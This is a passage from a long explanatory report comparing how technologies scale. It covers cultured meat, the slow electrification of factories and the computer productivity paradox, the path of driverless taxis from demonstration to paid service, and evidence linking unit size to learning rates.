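Governments have also restricted cultured meat. Italy and Hungary have banned it, as have the American states of Alabama, Florida and Montana. The European Union has not approved any. Its food safety authority could give its first opinion in early 2027, on duck cells from the French company Parima. Singapore cleared those cells for sale in April 2026. Britain allows companies to sell some cultured meat as pet food.

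Parima's chief executive, Nicolas Morin-Forest, said in November 2026 that the company now produces by the ton "at a price that makes sense", but the report of his remarks gives no price. By April, Parima and Vow had together made more than two tonnes of "finished-product equivalent", a measure that may include other ingredients. One 20-cubic-metre tank in Humbird's model would yield about 1.8 tonnes per batch, and his plant has 24 of them. Going from two tonnes a year to the 100,000 in his model would take 15 to 16 doublings.

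### Biology, capital or regulation

Regulation is probably the weakest of the three explanations. Italy's ban directly hurt Bruno Cell, an Italian company whose chief executive took part in the workshop, and slow approvals use up start-ups' limited money. But cultured meat is also scarce in the United States and Singapore, which have both approved it. Lifting every ban would give producers more customers, but it wouldn't make the cells cheaper.

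Lack of capital is a more serious obstacle. One plant of the kind Humbird describes would cost more than four times what the whole industry raised in 2025, and supplying 100,000 tonnes a year would take about 15 of them, for a total of nearly $5 billion. Without the money to build large plants, companies can't find out whether large plants work. But the industry needs so much capital largely because of biology. When cells double once a day and grow in small tanks at low density, producing each kilogram of meat takes a lot of steel. Investors might have accepted that expense if they had expected the meat to sell at a profit.

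Biology is therefore the most likely root cause, but a smaller industry is still possible. Cheap amino acids and simpler equipment might bring the cost down to between $15 and $25 a kilogram. That is too expensive for ordinary chicken, but perhaps not for foie gras, or for fat that improves the flavour of a plant-based sausage. Companies are now trying such uses, along with pet food and ingredients for cosmetics. These products could support the industry as calculators and offshore platforms once supported solar power, but only if larger volumes keep lowering costs.

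The closures can't show whether cultured meat will never scale or just can't scale yet, because companies that run out of money stop producing evidence. A better test would be to run a plant with several 20-cubic-metre tanks for a year on food-grade ingredients, with accounts that outsiders could check. If amino acids were cheap and the cells still cost more than $16, with cells doubling once a day and contamination ruining a fifth of the batches, the obstacle would look permanent for stirred tanks. It might not be for methods Humbird did not model, such as growing cells on edible scaffolds. If the plant sold cells at a profit for less than $16, his cost floor would be wrong.

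## Why factories took decades to electrify

Electric motors, unlike cultured meat, went on general sale early. Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower in 1885, and by late 1886 about 250 of them were running in American cities. But factories adopted motors slowly. In 1899 electricity drove less than 5% of American factory machinery, and the big gains in productivity came only in the 1920s.

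The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He was writing for economists who couldn't understand why productivity was growing so slowly during a wave of new electronics. He pointed out that someone in 1900 could have made the same complaint about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity.

### From one engine to many motors

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a steam-powered factory worked. One engine turned metal shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts, which drove the machines through more belts. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work called for a different order. In tall buildings the belts passed between floors through holes, which could also let fire spread.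 All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

The first electrified factories replaced the engine with an electric motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged. In 1895, electricity let a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, use water power from a dam upriver, but the mill still drove its 1,200 looms through shafts and belts, now turned by a single motor in the basement.

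During the 1890s some manufacturers began to use group drive, in which machines were divided into groups and each group had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors. Group drive let a manager shut down one department while the others kept working. It typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of a product's cost, so the saving was less than 1% of the total.

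The last step, unit drive, gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. A shared motor only has to meet the average demand of its group, but separate motors must each meet their own machine's peak, so unit drive often needed five to seven times the motor capacity. The savings in energy and maintenance did little more than cover the cost of the extra motors.

Unit drive was worthwhile because it let firms rearrange the factory. They could place machines in the order that work passed between them. Cranes could travel overhead where the shafts had been, workers could take portable tools to a large workpiece, and a failed motor stopped only one machine. Roofs and walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that firms could now build single-storey factories,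 with materials moving straight through.

In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The reports came from enthusiasts describing their successes to other engineers, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

### When the gains came

The table shows Devine's figures for American manufacturing. The electric share for 1889 comes from David's *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

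| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 72% in the 1920s, compared with 12% in the decade before. Output per unit of capital rose by half in ten years, after falling by half over the previous forty. According to David and Wright, total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together, grew by less than 1% a year for three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so the cause must have been something most of manufacturing shared.

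David also pointed out that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it has passed the halfway mark. A simple model shows why. Suppose a share s of production uses a method that cuts costs by a fraction k. Average cost is then 1 − ks, and productivity grows at the rate

k·s′/(1 − ks)

where s′ is the speed at which the share is rising. If the share follows the usual S-shaped curve, s′ is highest at 50%. The denominator keeps shrinking, which moves the peak in productivity growth a little later, to 54% if the method saves 30%. Electricity passed 50% just before 1919, so the American surge came at about the right time.

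But this arithmetic explains less than it seems to. Electricity's share rose by 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919 and by 25 in the following decade. If each electrified horsepower had brought the same saving, the two decades would have had similar gains. The most likely difference is that firms were switching to unit drive in the 1920s. Nobody collected statistics on which factories used unit drive, but it needs far more motor capacity, and power capacity per unit of capital rose by 36% in the 1920s after hardly changing since 1889. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online digest of David's 1990 paper, reports that the growth of motors used inside factories accounts statistically for about half of the acceleration in productivity.

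### What held the factories back

Electricity was expensive at first. In 1891 steam was cheaper for large plants, because big steam engines were fairly efficient and the young utilities could not supply much power. According to David's figures, the real price of electricity fell by 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920, when it reached about a fifth of its 1892 level. Steam turbines and long-distance transmission let utilities serve wide areas from a few large power stations, so small firms that could not have afforded a generating plant could now buy power. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity that manufacturers generated themselves, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57%.

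The price of electricity probably wasn't the main obstacle, however, because driving the machinery made up less than a tenth of production costs. A manufacturer who expected 20% more output from the same plant would have paid much more for electricity than for steam power. Samuel Vauclain, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts. The price mostly deterred people who thought of a motor as a substitute for a steam engine, as nearly everyone did in the early 1890s.

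David put more weight on the old factories. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes him attributing the slow pace to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Suppose an old steam-powered factory makes an item for $1.00 in wages, materials and fuel. A new electric factory could make it for $0.80, plus $0.30 to pay for the building and machines, or $1.10 in total. Someone without a factory would build the electric one, since a new steam factory would also require paying for a building and machines. But the owner of the old factory has already spent that money, and does better to keep running it until it wears out. Utilities therefore found it easier to sell power to firms that were putting up new buildings.

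Old plant can't be the whole explanation either. In Devine's figures, manufacturers' capital grew by 71% between 1909 and 1919, so at least two-fifths of their capital in 1919 was less than ten years old, though this estimate is rough because the figures include inventories. Yet output per hour rose by only 12% over that decade.

Factories electrified slowly partly because suitable machines were scarce. Toolmakers had always built machines for belts and pulleys, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. F. B. Duncan, an engineer of the time, called for a complete redesign of machine tools around the motor, but a 1928 textbook describes only a trend towards building motors into tools. Alternating-current motors were cheap, light and compatible with the growing utility networks, but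 operators could not easily vary their speed. This mattered less once factories had more specialised machines that ran at nearly constant speed.

Engineering knowledge was also scarce. Engineers argued over whether to use group or unit drive throughout the first quarter of the twentieth century, and as late as 1926 a General Electric specialist thought it difficult to choose between them without knowing all the operating conditions. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free, which suggests that its customers did not know how to do the work themselves.

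Even a firm with cheap power, a new building and the right machines had to reorganise the work. It had to decide where each machine should go, how materials would reach it and what the workers would do differently. Power, buildings, machines and reorganised work were all complements to the motor, much as steady orders and fixed rules were complements to cheap reactors in France and China. Because they also depended on one another, any estimate of how many years each one added to the delay would be guesswork. Toolmakers, for example, had little reason to redesign lathes until many factories had electricity, and factories gained less from electricity without the redesigned lathes.

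### How much of the surge was due to electricity

David and Wright give electricity only part of the credit. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50–70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring, and fewer workers left their jobs. David and Wright think the new factories and the new labour practices reinforced each other, which makes it hard to say what electrification would have achieved alone.

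Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, found that labour productivity accelerated along with electrification in the United States, Britain and Japan, but not in Germany. After separating the American trend from the business cycle, they estimated that the trend accelerated between 1906 and 1924, and that some of the rapid growth of the 1920s was an ordinary boom. David and Wright had already argued that the change was too large to be an effect of the cycle. They calculated that trend growth in output per hour jumped from 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1% in 1919–1929. If the acceleration did begin in 1906, it began when electricity supplied less than a quarter of factory power, well before the halfway mark.

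The same two economists, Ristuccia and Solomou, later became more sceptical. In *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, they added France to the comparison and concluded that electricity brought no general boost to productivity. They also compared 108 British industries in 1930 and 1935 and found at best a moderate correlation between electrification and labour productivity.

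The same data could also support David. Factories in the other four countries used about as much electricity per worker in the mid-1930s as American factories had in 1920, when the American surge had barely begun, so the gains abroad may still have been to come. The British comparison is harder to reconcile with his account, because industries that electrified more should have pulled ahead of those that electrified less. But it covers only five years, and the gains took American manufacturers decades. There is good evidence that electrification paid off late in the United States, but only weak evidence that it did so everywhere.

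### The computer as a second case

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the productivity paradox, or the Solow paradox. American output per hour grew by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3% from 1972 to 1988, and 0.8% from 1988 to 1996.

David's explanation was that the economy was still reorganising around the computer. Computers provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990, which he considered roughly comparable to the electrification of factories at the start of the twentieth century. Firms had mostly given personal computers to individual employees without redesigning the work around the machines, much as the Taftville mill had kept its shafts.

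Daniel Sichel, another economist, argued more simply that computers were too small a part of the economy to matter much. An input's contribution to growth is roughly its share of national income multiplied by its own growth rate. Hardware had a share of about 0.9% and grew by 17% a year, while software had a share of 0.7% and grew by 15%. Together they added only about 0.26 percentage points a year. David accepted that Sichel might be correct but thought this left the main puzzle unsolved. A small share can explain why computers did not raise growth, but something else must have made growth fall.

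Jack Triplett argued that the timing of electrification held no lesson for computers because computer prices had fallen much faster than electricity prices. David replied by citing Sichel's estimate that the price of computer services, including software, fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993, not much faster than the 7% a year for electricity between 1899 and 1948. He also thought the pace of adoption depended more on how easily firms could change the rest of their operations than on price. This second reply is stronger because power costs had mattered little to factories.

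Productivity growth did pick up after 1997, to around 2% a year by the time David was writing in 2000. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, says that studying electrification helped economists understand and predict this delayed payoff. But *Fourth industrial revolution and productivity growth* (2021) describes a broad and persistent slowdown in both labour productivity and total factor productivity in the decade after the 2008–2009 financial crisis, and Krugman asks whether the payoff from information technology lasted only ten years. By contrast, David and Wright see the high growth that followed the electrification of factories as continuing into the 1970s.

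Two cases are also a very small sample. Economists call such widely used inventions general purpose technologies. Ristuccia and Solomou cite the historian Alexander Field, who compared eleven published lists of them and found that only steam, electricity and information technology appeared on every list. Steam spread too slowly to produce a sudden surge. In 1870, more than 150 years after the first working engine, coal mining, cotton and metal manufacturing still used two-thirds of British steam power.

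David himself warned against using the dynamo to predict the computer's path. He later wrote that in 1990 the comparison could legitimately show that it was too soon to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge in productivity had to come. In June 2026, Krugman cautioned people who rely heavily on electrification to forecast the effects of AI. He thinks it is a good example but would give equal weight to the early end of the computer boom and to the great rise in productivity after the Second World War, which was not driven by any radical new technology.

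## How driverless cars went from demonstration to paid service

Factory owners could buy good electric motors long before they got much benefit from them. Driverless cars, by contrast, were unavailable to the public for most of their history. In 1987 a van near Munich could drive itself along an empty road at 96 kilometres an hour, but the public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020.

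### From Munich to Phoenix

Ernst Dickmanns, an aerospace engineer at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, and his team built a van with cameras, and computers that worked out from the images how to steer, accelerate and brake. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a motorway outside Munich. In 1995 Dickmanns's group sent a modified Mercedes saloon from Munich to Odense in Denmark and back. It drove itself for 95% of the 1,758 kilometres, in ordinary traffic, with a person ready to take over. On average it went about 9 kilometres before the system needed a reset.

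The American military research agency DARPA then ran three contests. In 2004 it offered a prize for crossing about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best entry got a little over seven miles. A year later five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. In 2007 the agency moved the contest to a mock town with other traffic, and six vehicles finished. Google hired several of the leading contestants and started its own project in 2009. Brooks rode in one of its cars in 2012, onto a California freeway and safely back to the office. In 2016 the project became a separate company, Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020.

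### The forecasts and the withdrawals

By 2015 the cars looked nearly finished, and companies began to promise dates.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, March 2015 | His team was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years | No driverless service was open to the public by then |
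| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels or pedals in a commercial ride service by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding the developer, Argo AI, which closed in October 2022 |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | A driverless taxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 and lost its California permits in 2023 |
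| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production, enough for a million rides a day | Far short of both numbers in 2026 |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla's first paid robotaxi rides came in June 2025, in Austin, with an employee in the front passenger seat |

These promises are famous largely because they failed, so the table can't show how often the industry was wrong. The companies also had a reason to sound confident, because they were competing for investors and engineers. Still, the forecasts tended to be much further off about how many driverless cars there would be than about when a driverless taxi service would exist. One did exist by 2021, though only in part of one metropolitan area. Linch's question was about the assumed number of cars.

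Several companies gave up after accidents. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver aboard, and in December 2020 Uber agreed to hand its programme to a rival. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the service in December 2024.

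Cruise and Waymo had both been running cars without drivers on the same city's streets, and to a passenger the two services would have looked much alike. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared their crashes per mile with those of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's rate was lower than the human one and Cruise's was considerably higher. (The comparison rests on only about a million Waymo miles and three-quarters of a million Cruise miles.)

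### Why a good demonstration proves so little

A driverless car that crashes once every 10,000 miles would have a 98.7% chance (e^(−132/10,000)) of finishing a 132-mile course without a crash, and a 99.9% chance of completing a ten-mile ride for journalists without one. But American vehicles were in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles in 2022, according to figures cited by Waymo. The car would therefore be about 30 times worse than the average driver, and nobody could tell from a ride like these. The organisers of a demonstration can also choose the route and the weather.

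Once a car can handle ordinary driving, it still has to handle many situations that are each rare. In January 2026, according to BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child*, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and federal regulators opened an investigation. Engineers can't easily prepare for every such case by waiting for it to happen. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015, and a situation that arises on average once every million miles would have had a 27% chance of never occurring in that distance.

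Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how much driving it would take to show that a car is safe enough. If R is the probability of getting through one mile without a failure, and C is the confidence required, then the number of failure-free miles needed is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher (2.996 divided by the human rate of 0.0000000109 deaths per mile). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do this. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles if there is one death and 711 million if there are three. Measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take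 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, counting only its five largest service areas. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's number, but Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reports three earlier fatal collisions, with Waymo at fault in none of them. If each killed one person, the raw rate is about one death per 100 million miles, close to the national average. The similarity means very little because three is a very small count, and the national figure includes rural roads and freeways and counts a death once even if several vehicles were in the crash. Waymo says it has too few miles to test deaths separately. At the 51 million miles it added between April and June, it would need about two more years to reach 711 million,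 if there are no more deaths.

No company could have proved on the road that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers before putting them into service. Driverless cars needed early passengers partly to produce that evidence, much as solar panels needed early buyers to bring the cost down.

### What the crash comparisons found

Injuries are common enough to measure much sooner. The published comparisons set Waymo's crashes without a driver against police records or insurance claims for human drivers in the same areas:

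| Miles | Benchmark | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 million | Insurance claims | 76% fewer property-damage claims, no injury claims |
| 7.1 million | Police records | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer injury crashes |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| 56.7 million | Police records | 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries |
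| 271.3 million | Police records | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

The studies of 3.8, 7.1 and 56.7 million miles went through peer review. Waymo describes the study of 25.3 million miles as still under review. The last row is Waymo's own update, which uses the same methods as the reviewed papers. The 56.7-million-mile study also sorted crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises that study as finding the largest drop in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

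Waymo's staff did much of this work, and the company collaborated with the reinsurer Swiss Re on the insurance studies. But the crash reports go to a federal regulator, and Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The results also depend on choices of method, such as how to account for unreported crashes. People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate from about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles to 3.77. Waymo's own rate is 0.67, which is 82% lower than the adjusted human rate and 74% lower than the unadjusted one.

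Even when the 25.3-million-mile study compared Waymo only with recent models, it found 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). This partly answers the objection that the average human driver is an easy benchmark to beat, being sometimes drunk and often in an older car. Crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%. Because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, this partly answers another objection, that Waymo's cars often travel with nobody inside who could be injured.

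The figures cover only surface streets in cities with almost no snow, and they are not adjusted for time of day. According to analysts cited in Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews Waymo's reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When Waymo's cars did make mistakes, it was nearly always by being too cautious. In October 2025, a routing error sent one onto a freeway it was not equipped to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts only crashes in which something touched the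 Waymo, so it would exclude this one. The human benchmark also excludes drivers who cause crashes without being hit, but a car that tends to stop in odd places may benefit more from this rule.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets. This evidence does not apply to other companies' cars, as Cruise's record shows.

### What each new city requires

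Copying the driving software to another car costs almost nothing, but a company has to rebuild much of the rest of the service in every city. Waymo spent about a year mapping and testing in Denver before it opened there, according to Metzger. Waymo's announcements from the summer of 2026 show the usual order. The cars first drive with a specialist behind the wheel, then with nobody behind the wheel and only employees as passengers. Next the company admits people from an interest list, and finally anyone with the app. In Dallas the last step took from February to August, by which time nearly 150,000 people from the list had ridden. Freeways and new vehicles each need another round of tests. In Dallas, Waymo had not yet begun testing on freeways without a specialist. It was also driving its new Hyundai model with specialists aboard, years after its software had begun driving other cars unsupervised.

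Expanding a driverless service also requires permits. California's regulator approved an expansion to 18 counties in August 2026. Waymo has arranged insurance and claims handling with Allianz Partners ahead of its launches in London and Munich.

The cars need depots, where staff charge and clean them, and remote staff who can help when the software can't determine what to do. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California between July and September, or about 1,760 a day. That is one for every 206 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. If the rate stays flat, remote assistance work will grow as fast as the mileage, but two quarters are too few to show that the rate will hold.

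Empty driving adds to the cost. In the same three months, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger, up from 41.1%. The average ride was 4.25 miles, but the cars drove 8.2 miles per ride. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new areas.

The price of the vehicle may matter less than it seems. In 2021 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said that a fully equipped car cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class. The Chinese company Baidu has said its purpose-built robotaxi costs under $30,000. A $150,000 car that lasted five years and gave 24 rides a day would add about $3.40 to the cost of each ride, compared with about 70 cents for a $30,000 car. Cheaper cars would help, but a service would still have to pay most of the cost of remote staff, depots and empty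 miles.

### How fast the service is growing

Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. That is a doubling about every five months. The article projected from this trend that Waymo would reach a million rides a week by early 2026.

Growth has been slower than that. In September 2026 Waymo gave a record 1.53 million rides in California, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. At that growth rate, rides would double about every 20 months. Rides for the whole quarter were 3% lower than in the previous quarter, partly because Waymo had taken its cars off freeways for more than two months.

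California is Waymo's most developed market, and the company has been adding others. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counts 14 cities in total, while *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo does not publish a breakdown of its fleet, so Herger cites Bloomberg's estimates, which add up to at least 3,600 vehicles, including more than 2,100 in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Cars in California averaged about 24 rides a day. If cars elsewhere were as busy, Waymo gave roughly 600,000 rides a week nationwide. The 4 million rides a month in Herger's title would require about 37 rides a day from each car.

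Mileage also points to slower growth. Waymo's total was 127 million miles at the end of September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). It reached 170.7 million in December, 220 million in March and 271.3 million in June, so the cars added about 44, 49 and 51 million miles in successive quarters. Part of the March increase came from including Atlanta for the first time (Waymo, 2026). However, these totals leave out the newest cities, where growth was probably fastest. In late October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week, about a sixth of the area in Bloomberg's September estimates (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

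Baidu also operates at this size. In October 2025 it reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in China, the number Waymo had reached six months earlier.

### Forty years, or six

Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. At its pace in the spring of 2026, Waymo would drive about 205 million miles a year in its five main areas, or about one in every 16,000 miles Americans drive. Brooks, who thinks technologies generally take decades to deploy at scale, calls this tiny, nearly forty years after the talk about the car near Munich. When he took a Waymo home in San Francisco, it dropped him somewhere else, even after he spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

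An optimist would measure the pace of scaling from a later date, because for most of those forty years no company had a car it could safely send out without a driver. Waymo (2023) announced its first million driverless miles in early 2023, and about three and a half years later the total was 271 times larger. Reaching 1% of American driving would require a little over seven more doublings of annual mileage. That would take about three years if mileage grew as fast as it did from 2023 to 2025, or about twelve if it grew only as fast as California's rides did over the past year.

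The optimist is probably right about the long wait. The number of rides grew quickly only after the cars had become reliable enough to drive alone, and more demand could not have produced that growth earlier. But reaching that level of reliability does not guarantee that growth stays fast. The early doublings started from very few rides, while each later one needs thousands more cars, with the depots and remote staff to support them. A company also has to make its cars reliable enough for each new set of conditions. Waymo's cars were good enough for city streets years before they carried the public on freeways, and they later had to stop using freeways for a summer. In Denver they will have to drive through a winter with regular snow, which the safety figures so far do not cover.

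## What the cases have in common and how often technologies fail to scale

Of the six technologies examined so far, only solar panels and electric motors have become both cheap and common. Driverless taxis are spreading but still rare. Nuclear plants supply much of the electricity in some countries but have not become steadily cheaper. Supersonic airliners and cultured meat have stayed scarce. Seven features might explain the difference.

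| | Supersonic airliners | Nuclear plants | Solar panels | Cultured meat | Electric factories | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost floor** | High: fuel and weight | None proven | Low: materials such as silver | Probably high: nutrients and tanks | Low | Unclear: remote staff, depots |
| **Size and number of units** | Very large; 14 Concordes in service | Very large; hundreds | Small; billions | Large plants; very few | Small motors; very many | Cars; thousands |
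| **Work on site** | Little | Most of the construction | Little for panels, more for solar plants | Building a sterile plant | Rearranging each factory | Mapping and testing each city |
| **Complements** | Overland routes | Fixed designs, steady orders, stable rules | Few at first; later grids and storage | Cheap food-grade nutrients | Cheap power, new buildings and machines | Depots, remote staff, permits |
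| **Substitute** | Strong: ordinary jets | Strong: other power stations | None on satellites; strong on the grid | Very strong: ordinary meat | Strong at first: steam engines already paid for | Strong: human drivers |
| **Reliability required** | Very high | Very high | Modest on the ground | High: contamination ruins batches | Modest | Very high |
| **Political restraint** | Overland ban | Strong in some countries | Little, and large subsidies | Bans in some places | Little | Permits, sometimes suspended |

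Solar panels differ from airliners and reactors in almost every row. They are small, factories make them by the billion, and when one fails its owner loses only a little electricity. The first buyers had no better option and didn't have to wait for anyone to build something else. Any one of these features could be the reason panels became cheap, or it may have taken several together. Six cases are too few to tell, because even if each of the seven features were only yes or no, there would be 128 combinations, and the cases cover six at most.

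Comparisons that hold the technology roughly constant are more useful. American and Chinese firms built similar reactors at very different costs, so rules and organisation matter a great deal. But Chinese costs levelled off, which suggests that good organisation can't make reactor costs keep falling the way solar panel costs have. Electric motors were also small and factory-made, but they still took forty years to transform manufacturing, so small units don't remove the need for complements. Governments subsidised Concorde as well as solar panels, so subsidies were not enough to make a technology scale.

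Small size, factory production and simple design are the hardest explanations to separate because they usually occur together. A factory can finish a product that is small enough to ship, and such a product tends to have fewer parts. Larger samples help a little to separate them.

### Small units

In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (2020), Wilson, Grubler and colleagues call an energy technology granular if its units are small, cheap and numerous, and lumpy if they are large and expensive. (Grubler also wrote the study of French reactor costs.) They plotted technologies from household appliances to power stations to see whether unit size was related to how each technology developed.

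Technologies with smaller units had higher learning rates, and unit size accounted for 33% of the variation in a simple fit. Technologies with cheaper units also spread faster, although unit cost accounted for only 22% of the variation in how long a technology took to go from 1% to 50% of its market.

The usual learning rate is based on total capacity, so doubling the size of each unit counts the same as making twice as many units, even though it gives an industry much less practice. Wilson and colleagues therefore calculated a second learning rate, which is based on the number of units and excludes the savings from making them bigger. Unit size again accounted for 33% of the variation, but the statistical support was weaker.

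Unit size alone doesn't determine how fast a technology spreads. Cars are fairly small, but they took longer to spread than any other technology in the sample because they required new roads and changed how people organised their lives. Nuclear power and flue-gas desulphurisation, which removes sulphur from power-station smoke, have large units and became more expensive with experience, but they still spread quickly with strong government support.

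*Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies* (Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan, 2020) ran a similar test on published learning rates for 41 energy technologies. The rates ranged from −2% for pumped hydroelectric storage to 39% for central air conditioners. Each tenfold reduction in unit size was associated with a learning rate 1.5 percentage points higher. On the fitted line, technologies under 10 kilowatts have learning rates above 17%, and those over 100 megawatts have rates below 11%. This difference compounds with each doubling of capacity. After growing from a megawatt to a terawatt, about 20 doublings, a technology with an 11% learning rate costs four times as much, relative to its starting cost, as one with a 17% rate.

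But size accounted for only 22% of the variation, and it can't explain most of the contrast between solar panels and reactors. A 1,000-megawatt reactor is 2.5 million times the size of a 400-watt panel, a difference of 6.4 powers of ten. At 1.5 points per power of ten, the panel's learning rate should be about 10 points higher. The solar rate since 1976 is 26%, while the nuclear rate has recently been about zero even in China.

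Sources also differ on the learning rate for nuclear power. In the sample that Sweerts and colleagues used, the two lowest rates are for hydroelectric technologies, at 1% and −2%, so the rate for nuclear power must be above 1%. Wilson and colleagues put it far below zero, and Eash-Gates and colleagues put the American rate at −115%. The relationship is so loose that changing a few such points could shift it noticeably.

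The trend may also partly reflect some difference other than size between consumer goods and power stations. Products that use energy, such as appliances and vehicles, are smaller than technologies that supply it, and their average learning rate was 20%, compared with 10% for the supply technologies. Sweerts and colleagues accept that separate fits for each group cast doubt on the overall comparison. The IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, reprinted the result as its Figure 5.15, which plots the same 41 technologies and so adds no independent evidence.

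### Complexity and customisation

Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, classify technologies by how complex their design is and how much users must adapt them to each place, instead of by size. They reviewed published learning rates for low-carbon technologies (12 technologies, according to IIT Delhi) and sorted the technologies into three levels of each property.

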